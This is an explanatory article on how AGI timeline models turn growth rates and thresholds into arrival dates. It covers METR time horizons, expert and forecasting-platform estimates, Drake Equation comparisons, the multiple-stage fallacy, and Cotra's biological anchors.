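# What the evidence can and cannot support in models that estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive

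## How a timeline model produces a date

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns inputs about AI progress into a date, or a distribution of dates, for a stated milestone. The milestone of most interest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do, though each model defines it more narrowly. The models range from back-of-the-envelope calculations to hundreds of lines of code, but most have the same three parts: a starting level, a rule for how fast that level grows, and a threshold at which the modeller considers the milestone reached.

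### The basic formula

If growth is steady, the core fits on one line:

date = start + doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

The present level is how capable the best AI is today on the modeller's chosen scale, and the start is the day of that measurement. The threshold is the level that counts as the milestone. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double. Log2 gives the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. For example, log2(8) is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

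In a made-up example, the best AI in January 2026 can handle tasks that take a person one hour. A modeller decides that AGI would have to handle 64-hour tasks, and finds that the length of task AI can handle doubles every six months. Going from one hour to 64 takes six doublings, or 36 months, so the formula gives January 2029.

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, even a large error in the threshold changes the wait by only a few doublings. If the right threshold were 512 hours, eight times higher, the wait would grow by three doublings, or 18 months. An error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally, so a doubling time that is 50% longer makes the whole wait 50% longer.

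The *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a calculation that produces a date by extrapolating revenue. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group took the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculated when it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. At that rate, revenue doubles about every 5.9 months. The target is 5,000 times the starting figure, so reaching it takes 12.3 doublings, or about six years, which gives a date of the end of 2031. The group gives this result only some weight. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and it is unclear what revenue would amount to AGI.

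The formula assumes a fixed doubling time. Some modellers instead assume superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. This makes the estimated date earlier, sometimes by years.

### Parameters, ranges and simulations

Some of a model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, come from measurement and others from judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which revised the group's model in April, changed both kinds. New measurements led to a shorter doubling time, down from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's version and 4.5 in Eli Lifland's, so the two chose slightly different values based on the same data. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole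 coding staff, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold makes the estimated arrival of an automated coder about six months earlier.

Since nobody knows the right value of most parameters, modellers give each one a range with a probability attached. An 80% range of four to nine months for the doubling time means that the modeller sees an 80% chance that the true value lies between those figures. The made-up example can show what happens next. Suppose that doubling times of four, six and nine months are equally likely, and so are thresholds of 8, 64 and 512 hours:

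| Doubling time | Threshold 8 hours | Threshold 64 hours | Threshold 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 6 months | July 2027 | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| 9 months | April 2028 | July 2030 | October 2032 |

The median result is January 2029, and four of the nine results come earlier. Someone could report this table as "a 44% chance of AGI before 2029". The arithmetic would be correct, but the percentage would describe the ranges the modeller picked, not an observed frequency. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same job with thousands of runs, each drawing the parameters at random from their ranges, and the modeller takes the median and spread from the results.

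A simulation contains only the uncertainty its makers put in. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal critically examined the code behind the AI 2027 forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. The modellers drew the doubling time from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios, where twice the middle value is as likely as half of it), with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. But they set the present level at exactly 15 minutes in every run, although the published measurement had clear error bars. On its own, this fault mattered little under steady growth. If the true figure had been 7.5 minutes, the date would have been later by one doubling, or about 4.5 months.

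A modeller runs a sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs matter, changing one parameter or assumption at a time and recording how far the date moves. A parameter is identifiable if the available data could determine its value. Past doubling times are identifiable, at least roughly, from a series of measurements, but the threshold for AGI is much harder to estimate because there is no agreed case of an AI crossing it. A backcast runs the model backwards to check whether it reproduces the past. A successful backcast provides some evidence for the growth rule but very little for the threshold.

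### Time horizon and effective compute

Recent models rely mainly on two quantities. The first is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that times people on a set of mostly software tasks and then runs AI systems on the same tasks. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds at four in five tasks that take a person an hour, though the system itself may finish much sooner.

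The scale is convenient because it has natural units and scores on it have risen fairly smoothly, but its meaning outside the test is less certain. As titotal points out, METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, and a comparison with experts on familiar work would give shorter horizons. In November 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart measures benchmark performance and that extrapolations from it greatly overstate how long a real research task an AI can complete.

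The other quantity is effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains with ten times as much computation as before, and new methods get the same result from a third of the computation, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold. Effective compute can't be measured directly, because the algorithmic gain is itself an estimate. Its advantage is that a model can account separately for changes in chip supply, investment and research staff, each of which can speed up or slow down. Extending a line through past time horizons assumes the trend will continue regardless of those changes.

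The AI Futures Model combines the two approaches. It uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then calculates when a leading company will have that much.

### The main families of models

The oldest approach compares computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated when machines would match the brain's operations per second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and gave a median date of 2050.

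Benchmark extrapolation bases the forecast on test results instead of comparisons with the brain. The modeller picks the score that counts as the milestone and extends a trend such as METR's time horizon until it reaches that score.

Another family of models adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The key input is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch, add such a loop to a brain-based compute requirement, while the AI Futures Model adds one to a benchmark trend.

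Models built on reference-class priors don't use measurements of AI capability. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson used only the inputs to research (years of work, numbers of researchers, computation) and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He took his starting odds from comparable efforts, then lowered them to account for the research that had already failed to produce AGI.

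Other models estimate the chance of AGI by a set year instead of a date. The modeller lists the steps that must all succeed and multiplies their probabilities. Four steps at 60% each give a 13% chance.

### Where estimates stand

Surveys and forecasting platforms show how far informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported the answers of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, alongside those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Its demanding definition of AGI required a system to be on sale, to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

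The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Readers often overlook that these dates are conditional. Without the condition, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%), and the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

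The panel also forecast time horizons, which can be checked with the basic formula. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which would take the horizon past eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the panel's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may not have reconciled the two answers. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This gives some reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too late, but only some, because the panel's definition of AGI covers far more than software.

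Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave earlier dates in late October 2026. The median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was September 2027. Both questions define the system by a list of tests, which for the general system include a long adversarial conversation and the assembly of a model car. A system could pass these tests and still not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The forecasts have also shifted, with the median for the general system moving from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October, then back to November 2030 a year later.

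People who build AI tend to name earlier years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Looser definitions give even earlier dates. In an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll's wording covered a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The sample is small, but that answer would hardly be possible under the Forecasting Research Institute's wording.

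At the early end of the range, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought their direction was right but put the chance somewhat under 50%. Such a system is a different milestone from AGI, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects both different thresholds and real disagreement about the speed of development.

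### Two versions of the criticism

Critics of timeline models often compare them to the Drake Equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying guesses. The strong version of this criticism is that a model with enough adjustable inputs can produce any date, so its output is uninformative. The weaker version is that the output is somewhat informative, but the date depends mainly on inputs nobody has measured.

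These claims need different evidence. To establish the strong one, a critic has to show that inputs which fit the past, and which reasonable people would accept, still produce widely different dates. Absurd inputs are not enough, since any formula gives absurd answers to those. The nine made-up results above run from 2027 to 2032. If the input ranges behind them were sound, the table would rule out many dates, and the argument would have to be about the ranges.

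A sensitivity analysis is enough to support the weaker claim, and the modellers have supplied part of the case. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement over superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". titotal found that one forecaster in the AI 2027 model set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months and another set it at 10 years, which is 80 times as long. If growth continued at the model's starting pace without speeding up, that difference alone would move the date by 28 months.

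The AI Futures Project argues that forecasters make these judgements anyway, and that a model lets others see and change them. Its members' best guess is also that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone. The first point is a fair answer to the objection that the equations conceal guesswork, but it doesn't help forecasters choose between 1.5 months and 10 years.

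## The Drake Equation and chains of multiplied guesses

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake was planning a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, about whether anyone could detect civilisations around other stars. He needed an agenda, so he listed the things one would have to know. Multiplied together, they gave N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

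The participants spent two days discussing the factors, and many astronomers still use the equation mainly as a list of topics. Jill Tarter, a pioneer of the search, called it "a great way to organize our ignorance" in National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*. The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* says that nobody can solve the equation or even calculate it accurately, but that it is useful for discussion.

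### The seven factors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, reviewed what scientists know about each factor and chose a range for it:

| Factor | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | Measurement |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | Measurement |
| ne | Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 | Partly measurement |
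| fl | Share of those on which life arises | Over 100 orders of magnitude | Guess |
| fi | Share of those on which intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 | Guess |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | Guess |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion | Guess |

Astronomers can observe star formation and planets, but Earth is the only known case for the last four factors in the Drake equation. Earth is also a biased sample, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life arose. Life's presence here is therefore weak evidence of how often it arises elsewhere.

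The range for fl is so wide because the chance of assembling a complex molecule by random search falls exponentially with the molecule's size. Moderate uncertainty about how large the first self-copying molecules had to be therefore becomes enormous uncertainty about how often they form.

Drake's group worked with much narrower guesses. They supposed that one star formed each year, that a fifth to a half of stars had planets, and that each of those stars had one to five habitable planets. They guessed that 10% to 20% of intelligent species would send signals, and that those species would keep sending for 1,000 to 100 million years (L). The low guesses multiply to 20 civilisations and the high ones to 50 million, with L alone accounting for a 100,000-fold difference. The group also set fl and fi to exactly 1, which assumes that life and intelligence arise on every habitable planet. This removed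 what Sandberg and colleagues consider the largest uncertainty in the equation.

### How errors multiply

Suppose each of seven guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If all seven are off by that much in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of ten million. Usually some errors cancel. If the errors are independent, the product's typical error, in orders of magnitude, grows with the square root of the number of guesses. The square root of seven is about 2.6, so the product is typically off by a factor of about 400.

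When one factor is far more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product. If six factors have a typical error of one order of magnitude, the seventh has an error of eight, and the errors are independent, the product's typical error is √(6 × 1² + 8²), or about 8.4 orders of magnitude. Perfect knowledge of the six would reduce it only to 8. Better data on stars and planets therefore does little to narrow the Drake equation's estimate of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Better data on the other inputs would likewise do little to narrow a timeline model's forecast if one guess dominated its uncertainty.

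Sandberg and colleagues mainly criticised the use of point estimates, which are single best guesses with no range around them. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best single guess for each is 0.1, and nine of those multiply to one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 expected civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of there being none. Anyone who believed this calculation would be puzzled to see no sign of other civilisations. This puzzle is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where all the aliens were.

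They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the full ranges, and this time the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of runs. The average across the runs was still 100 civilisations, but a minority of runs with very high numbers pulled it up. In half of the runs the expected number was below about nine, because a few low draws are enough to shrink the product.

They tried two methods on the real equation. In the first, they collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. There was a 30% chance that N was below 1, which they treated as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. In the second, they used the ranges in the table. The mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of being alone rose to 52%.

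The second result depends on their own judgement of what biologists don't know, and other ranges would give other percentages. The case against point estimates depends much less on those ranges. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about the origin of life alone left a 41% chance that N was below 1. titotal made the same kind of objection to the fixed starting level in the AI 2027 code.

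### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) builds a long chain of this kind for AI. It was written by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked on it at OpenAI. They entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

They set a demanding milestone: AI would have to perform nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale. A superhuman system that cost too much to replace most workers would not count. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the ones above it had been met. The last two columns below show every estimate raised by 10 and 20 percentage points, with a ceiling of 98%.

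| Condition, by 2043 | Their estimate | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 26% | 36% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
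| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **2.1%** | **7.0%** |

Adding 10 percentage points to each estimate makes the result about five times as high, and adding 20 makes it about 17 times as high. Ten equal estimates of 58% would give the original result, 0.4%. To reach the judges' lowest figure, 10%, each would have to be 79%, and to reach their highest, 45%, each would have to be 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin their reasons for the estimates on algorithms and fast learning with "Hard to say". It would be difficult to show from evidence that either number should be 60% and not 75%.

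They did more work on the 16% for running costs. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged computers to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and expected hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. The 16% is therefore calculated from wide probability distributions, but one of them describes the needs of a machine nobody has built. Raising this estimate alone to 50% would raise the product to 1.2%.

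The table also gives some support to their claim that reaching 10% would take probabilities that seem unreasonably high, since adding 20 points to every estimate still leaves the result below 10%. If the ten conditions are all necessary and the estimates are properly conditional, ordinary errors in individual numbers don't bring their result up to the judges' range. Most of the dispute is therefore about those two assumptions.

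### The multiple-stage fallacy

The probability that A, B and C all happen equals the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both. This is a theorem, so multiplying is valid, but it is difficult to estimate each of these probabilities correctly.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference article that quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with a political forecast. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which implied at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%. A low starting estimate may have been reasonable.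 Silver's error was more likely to keep the last two stages at 50% even if Trump passed the first four, because passing them would mean that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

A made-up case shows how large this error can be. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 26% chance if it is hard. The average for any one step is 58%, so a forecaster who multiplies ten averages gets 0.4%. The correct answer is 17%, because there is a 50% chance that AGI is easy, and in that case all ten steps succeed 35% of the time. Estimates that assume all earlier steps succeeded would start at 58% for the first step, rise to 76% for the second and 85% for the third, and approach 90% after that, because each success is evidence that AGI is easy.

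Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger and said they had conditioned their estimates. For example, they assumed that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today, and they would have given a substantially lower probability without that assumption. They also thought such a world would face a higher risk of war and regulation. Their estimates don't climb as they do in the made-up case, but the ten conditions differ in difficulty, so that alone doesn't prove an error. According to Arbital, even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little when they only imagine earlier successes, and the table doesn't show whether that happened here.

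Critics also objected that some of the conditions can compensate for each other, so falling short on one need not end the project. Better algorithms could run on fewer chips, which would lower both the running cost and the need for new factories. A more capable AI could do useful work with clumsier robots. Similarly, if a journey has five legs, each equally likely to run early or late by similar amounts, the chance that the whole journey finishes on time is about one in two, because an early leg can make up for a late one. Multiplying the chances for the five legs would instead give one in 32.

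They answer in the paper that the steps are generic and don't assume a particular algorithm or design, except that AGI by 2043 will run on transistors made in expensive factories. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders added that the figures for wars and pandemics are the chances that such events don't delay AGI past 2043, not the chances that they don't happen. He expected delays to matter because AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period, leaving little slack. The derailment estimates therefore depend on pessimism about the earlier steps. Anyone who expects the technology in the early 2030s should raise the probabilities of both completing the earlier steps and avoiding derailment, because the project would then have years to recover from a war or a recession. Sanders agreed that the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself.

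Long lists of steps also tend to produce low answers because people avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95%, all ten succeed 60% of the time. A cautious forecaster who puts each at 85% gets 20%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Someone who lists ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each a 10% chance gets a 65% chance that at least one works, and can raise the answer further by thinking of more routes.

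Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". In an appendix, they list 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways to reach it, which would suggest a neutral starting estimate of 9%. They admit that someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could start from 91%. They meant this to defend their estimate of 0.4%, by showing that it is not necessarily a more extreme claim than 20%. But it also shows how strongly the answer can depend on how a forecaster divides up the future.

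Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up the method altogether, which seems too strong. Every fault described here lies in the choice of steps or in the numbers attached to them, and because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published both, critics could say where they disagreed. A forecaster who announces only "20% by 2043" may have made the same errors, but nobody could find them. It is better to treat the 0.4% as the result of one set of judgements, and to ask for separate evidence that the steps are necessary.

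### Drake-style equations for risk

Rohit Krishnan's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* also directly imitates the Drake Equation, but it estimates the chance of a dangerous AI rather than an arrival date. It multiplies the probabilities of nine conditions. The AI must have real intelligence, goals of its own and the ability to act in the world. It must also be uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, able to improve itself, deceptive and fast to develop.

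Krishnan assumed that the nine factors were independent. He was not very worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, because someone who estimates each factor with the others in mind will adjust for the connections. But these adjusted factors are conditional probabilities, so he can't also treat them as independent. His exercise worked better as an agenda than as an estimate. He had started out thinking that concerns about AI safety were silly, and listing the variables made him much more sympathetic to them.

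Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* applies Sandberg and colleagues' method to the same question, replacing single estimates with distributions. It puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale, and one reader questioned whether this was the right way to get an overall probability.

This is a good objection. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the geometric mean is 2%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is about 20%. Bates's own distribution gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, and that alone adds more than 2.6 percentage points to the overall probability. His 1.6% is therefore too low to use as betting odds, even if every input is right.

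Sandberg and colleagues avoided this problem because they asked how often N falls below 1, and wide distributions change that answer a great deal. Widening the distributions doesn't change the average of a product if the factors are independent and each keeps the same average. Under those conditions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could put an error bar around each of their ten probabilities and still get 0.4%. The result would rise if the errors were linked, as in the example of easy and hard AGI.

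### How far the analogy extends to timeline models

The comparison with the Drake equation is strongest where a timeline model needs a number for something that has never been observed. Scientists have only one example of life arising from which to estimate fl, the fraction of habitable planets where life appears, and forecasters have no example of AGI from which to estimate the threshold in their models.

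The Drake comparison came up in an online exchange about Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which predicts that AGI will arrive when someone can afford the computation it needs. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought was right and got a median of about 2030, compared with her 2050. Another participant asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, if the model could give either date. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he found this hard to establish. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

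A third participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation. Early estimates from that equation put the number of civilisations in the galaxy between a thousand and 100 million, and astronomers have found none, but the error could lie entirely in the inputs. The same could be true of Cotra's model. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a model's structure because its date looks wrong. But Drake's equation is true almost by definition, whereas Cotra's model assumes that enough computation, combined with steadily improving methods, will produce AGI, and that assumption could be false. Even a sound equation gives a reliable answer only if its inputs are known.

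The comparison is weaker where a model uses a regular series of measurements. METR has measured the time horizons of successive AI systems, and companies report their revenue, but nobody has a yearly record of how many planets have developed life. Forecasters can use such a series to make predictions that may be proved wrong within a year, which is not possible for Drake's N. For instance, a single new measurement could show that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel set its time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 too low. But such a test, like a backcast, provides little evidence about the threshold.

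If growth is steady, an error in a timeline model's threshold also affects the date much less than an error in one of Drake's factors affects N. N is proportional to each factor, so if L is wrong by eight orders of magnitude, N is too. An error of the same size in the threshold amounts to about 27 doublings, or nine years at a four-month doubling time. That is still enough to ruin a forecast for 2030. If growth stalls, the error could keep the model from ever reaching the threshold.

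A reader of Krishnan's essay pointed out that people can respond to advances in AI and change what happens next, whereas Drake's factors stay the same whatever astronomers do. This makes some AI inputs harder to forecast than the share of stars with planets, even when the past data are good. If a government restricted development or companies doubled their spending, a trend measured under earlier conditions would no longer apply.

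When Sandberg and colleagues took into account that no civilisation has been detected, their median for fl fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observations they used, while their median for L fell by a factor of two at most. The evidence had the most effect on the least certain factor. This suggests that if time horizons kept growing at the expected rate but no automated coder appeared on the predicted date, forecasters would have reason to raise the threshold substantially and leave the doubling time almost unchanged.

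## How much capability or compute counts as enough

A growth trend alone isn't enough to estimate when AGI will arrive, so every timeline model also needs a threshold for how much capability or compute AGI requires. Until somebody builds AGI, observation can only set a lower bound on that threshold. If companies have trained systems with a given amount of computation and none was AGI, that amount wasn't enough with the methods they used. Nobody has observed an upper bound, so modellers have tried to estimate the threshold from the brain, the statistics of text and the length of the tasks people do.

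### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. She defined transformative AI as AI that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates, which she called anchors, each based on a different comparison with biology.

Cotra calculated two of the anchors by simple multiplication. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each about as complex as a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ operations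 per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations.

She raised the median a thousandfold from 10²⁴ because AI systems needed far more experience than a person gets. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She admitted that the size of the increase was somewhat arbitrary. Without it, the anchor would already have failed, since by 2024 the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ operations.

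The other four anchors use a formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters in the network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. She estimated P at about 3 × 10¹⁴ based on existing networks, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the network.

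H, the effective horizon, is how much experience each example takes. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. That feedback comes almost at once for a system that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a business. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest uncertainty. She split the range into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) horizons and made each a separate anchor.

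The remaining anchor replaces P with the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. Cotra was sceptical of it, partly because a mouse's genome is about the same size. If genome size determined the cost, training a system to pick up unfamiliar video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million, but researchers had tried to build one and failed.

Cotra then cut off the low end of each distribution. She reasoned that if the 10²³ operations used to train AlphaStar were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ and reduced the probabilities between there and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon anchor, but less than 5% from each of the others, which gave higher estimates.

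She gave 30% of the weight to the medium horizon, 35% to the short and long horizons together, and 25% to the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors together. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

To convert a compute requirement into a date, Cotra forecast the price of computation, the amount a developer would spend on one training run, and the reduction in compute needed as algorithms improve. Together these give the effective compute available in each year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of her distribution for required compute that lies below the available amount. Her median date was 2050.

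Effective compute takes 1 / log10(yearly growth factor) years to grow tenfold, or 1.7 years if it grows fourfold a year. The table assumes constant fourfold growth for each anchor, starting from AlphaStar's 10²³ in 2020. This simplifies Cotra's calculation, which used growth rates that changed over time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, those rates turned out too low.

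| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Year reached at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2033 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2037 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2039 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2045 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2050 |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude but only 22 years. The range in years is narrow given how much the assumptions differ, but it is still very wide for anyone making plans.

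A single guess inside one anchor can also move the date by years. In one of Cotra's sketches, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills that play out fastest, the same share of what is left goes to the next fastest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% lengthens the effective horizon about 150,000-fold, from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which adds nearly nine years if compute grows fourfold a year. Cotra found that differing intuitions about how far short-horizon skills carry over to long-horizon ones were an important source of disagreement about timelines.

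### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the brain comparison is irrelevant because brains and computers turn resources into intelligence in such different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. The brain's operations per second can be used to estimate a date only if future AI systems get about as much intelligence out of each operation as the brain does, and there was no evidence for that.

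Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that better methods reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. The blogger Scott Alexander describes his argument in *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. It concerns AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. If progress halves the computation needed every three years or so, someone using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks. If AGI also depends on ideas nobody has had yet, an estimate of the computation it would require with 2020 methods may not mean much.

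One reply is that the brain still provides an upper limit on the computation needed, because engineers will match it once they have the same amount, or could match it with less if a better learning method exists. But this works only if engineers have found a method at least as good as the brain's by then, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could assume. The limit also depends on which biological quantity is used. Hans Moravec's brain comparison in 1988 pointed to 2010. The evolution anchor is a safer limit, but in the simplified table above it isn't reached until 2050, so it rules out very little before then.

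The objection weakens the middle of Cotra's distribution most. Her range reasonably reflects that the compute required could be almost anything between what a human brain performs during childhood and what all animal brains have performed over the history of animal life. Her median of 2050 also depends on how she weighted the anchors, and no measurement supports giving the medium horizon 30% rather than 10% or 50%.

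### Epoch's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch tried to derive the requirement from language models rather than the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method and tests how sensitive it is. Epoch assumed that if a judge can't distinguish an AI's work from a human expert's, the AI is as good as the expert at that work. It chose writing scientific papers as the task because it considered automating science the most likely way for software to transform society.

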